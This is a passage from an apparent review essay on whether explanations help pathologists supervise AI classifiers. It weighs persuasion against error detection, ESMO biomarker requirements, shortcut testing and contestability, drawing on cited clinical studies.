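An explanation that helps doctors tell right from wrong should make them agree with the classifier more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Suppose instead that the text only persuades, raising agreement by five percentage points in both cases. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, doctors' accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If it is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4.5 points. Persuasive text therefore appears more useful when the classifier is more accurate, even though the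 share of the classifier's errors that doctors catch falls by five points with either classifier.

A doctor who always agrees with a classifier that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. A hospital might accept that accuracy, but it couldn't count on the doctor as a safeguard. To find out whether captions help pathologists supervise a classifier, a study has to report the pathologists' accuracy separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions, and include enough wrong ones to measure it.

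The other studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues also show trust and accuracy changing independently. Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave 223 doctors X-rays with or without marks showing the evidence for a suggestion. With the marks, doctors in internal and emergency medicine diagnosed more accurately but were no more confident in their diagnoses. Radiologists showed no measurable improvement in accuracy or confidence.

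Naiseh and colleagues (2023) studied 41 doctors and pharmacists reviewing chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants accepted the system's recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. In an earlier study by the same team, some participants skipped the explanations, while others looked in them for confirmation of what they already thought.

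Of the ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten. They also warn that more trust is not always better, since doctors can trust wrong advice as well as doubt correct advice.

### The case against requiring explanations

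The European Society for Medical Oncology's panel used a Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* that the panel agreed on three essential requirements for a biomarker. These do not include explainability. They are a sound reference standard, good performance, and evidence that the biomarker works in every setting where doctors will use it.

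The panel recommends experiments to detect shortcuts. For example, developers can remove clinically relevant tissue and check that performance falls more than when they alter the background. They can also add stains, blur or printed text to see whether the model reacts to them. Developers run these tests before doctors use the model, and none of the examples involves giving the doctor a written reason for each patient. The ink detector would probably fail such a test, however good its captions were.

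Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation until suitable methods exist, both on a developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

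The X-ray experiment supports their concern about individual patients, since the doctors could not reliably tell from the text which suggestions were wrong. But validation can also miss shortcuts. If every hospital in a validation study marks its worst lesions with ink, a model that detects the ink will pass. External data help only if they lack the link between the shortcut and the disease, and someone may have to suspect the shortcut before looking for such data.

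Many pathologists seem comfortable with AI that doesn't explain itself. In interviews for *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted in pathology?* (2022), most participants did not object to a black box as long as someone had evaluated it properly. Several pointed out that pathologists are black boxes too, since experienced ones may find it hard to explain a diagnosis and the doctors who receive their reports don't normally question the conclusion. Some interviewees also worried that insisting on explanations could limit what AI can do.

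The comparison with human experts is partly fair, because a pathologist's stated reasons may also leave out what actually prompted the diagnosis. But a colleague who doubts the diagnosis can ask the pathologist to look again. A classifier can also make errors that no colleague would anticipate, such as mistaking ink for dysplasia, which a pathologist is unlikely to do.

### Finding faults and contesting results

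Supporters of explanations stress this risk of unexpected failure. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) describes a better understanding of algorithmic decisions as essential to avoid mistakes and harm to patients. Innani and colleagues suggest that the need for explanation depends on the task. A tool that outlines nuclei may need little explanation because a pathologist can inspect the outlines. Doctors can't check a prediction of whether a patient will respond to a treatment in the same way, so a tool that makes such predictions may need stronger evidence about how it works.

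The ESMO panel and supporters of explanations both want developers to look for shortcuts. An explanation used for this purpose can be slow and technical, and a specialist can examine hundreds of cases before drawing a conclusion. Most of the evidence against written explanations comes from a different use, in which a doctor has less than a minute to decide whether to believe a single prediction.

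Explanations may also help people contest a result. Innani and colleagues define contestability as the ability of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal a model's output. In their example, a pathologist overrides a suggested Gleason grade, records the disagreement in the report and triggers a review. The pathologist could do all of this without an explanation, but a stated reason gives them something specific to dispute. If the system grades a tumour as pattern 4 because of cribriform glands, the pathologist can check whether those glands are present.

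If the system cites cribriform glands that aren't there, whether the pathologist should override the grade depends on how the system produced that reason. In a strict concept bottleneck, correcting the score for cribriform glands also corrects the grade, but if a separate captioning model wrote the sentence, the grade may still be right. Kayser and colleagues found that participants were less accurate with misleading heatmaps, including poor ones shown with correct suggestions, than with no explanation. A pathologist who rejects a correct diagnosis because of a bad caption would be making the same kind of mistake.
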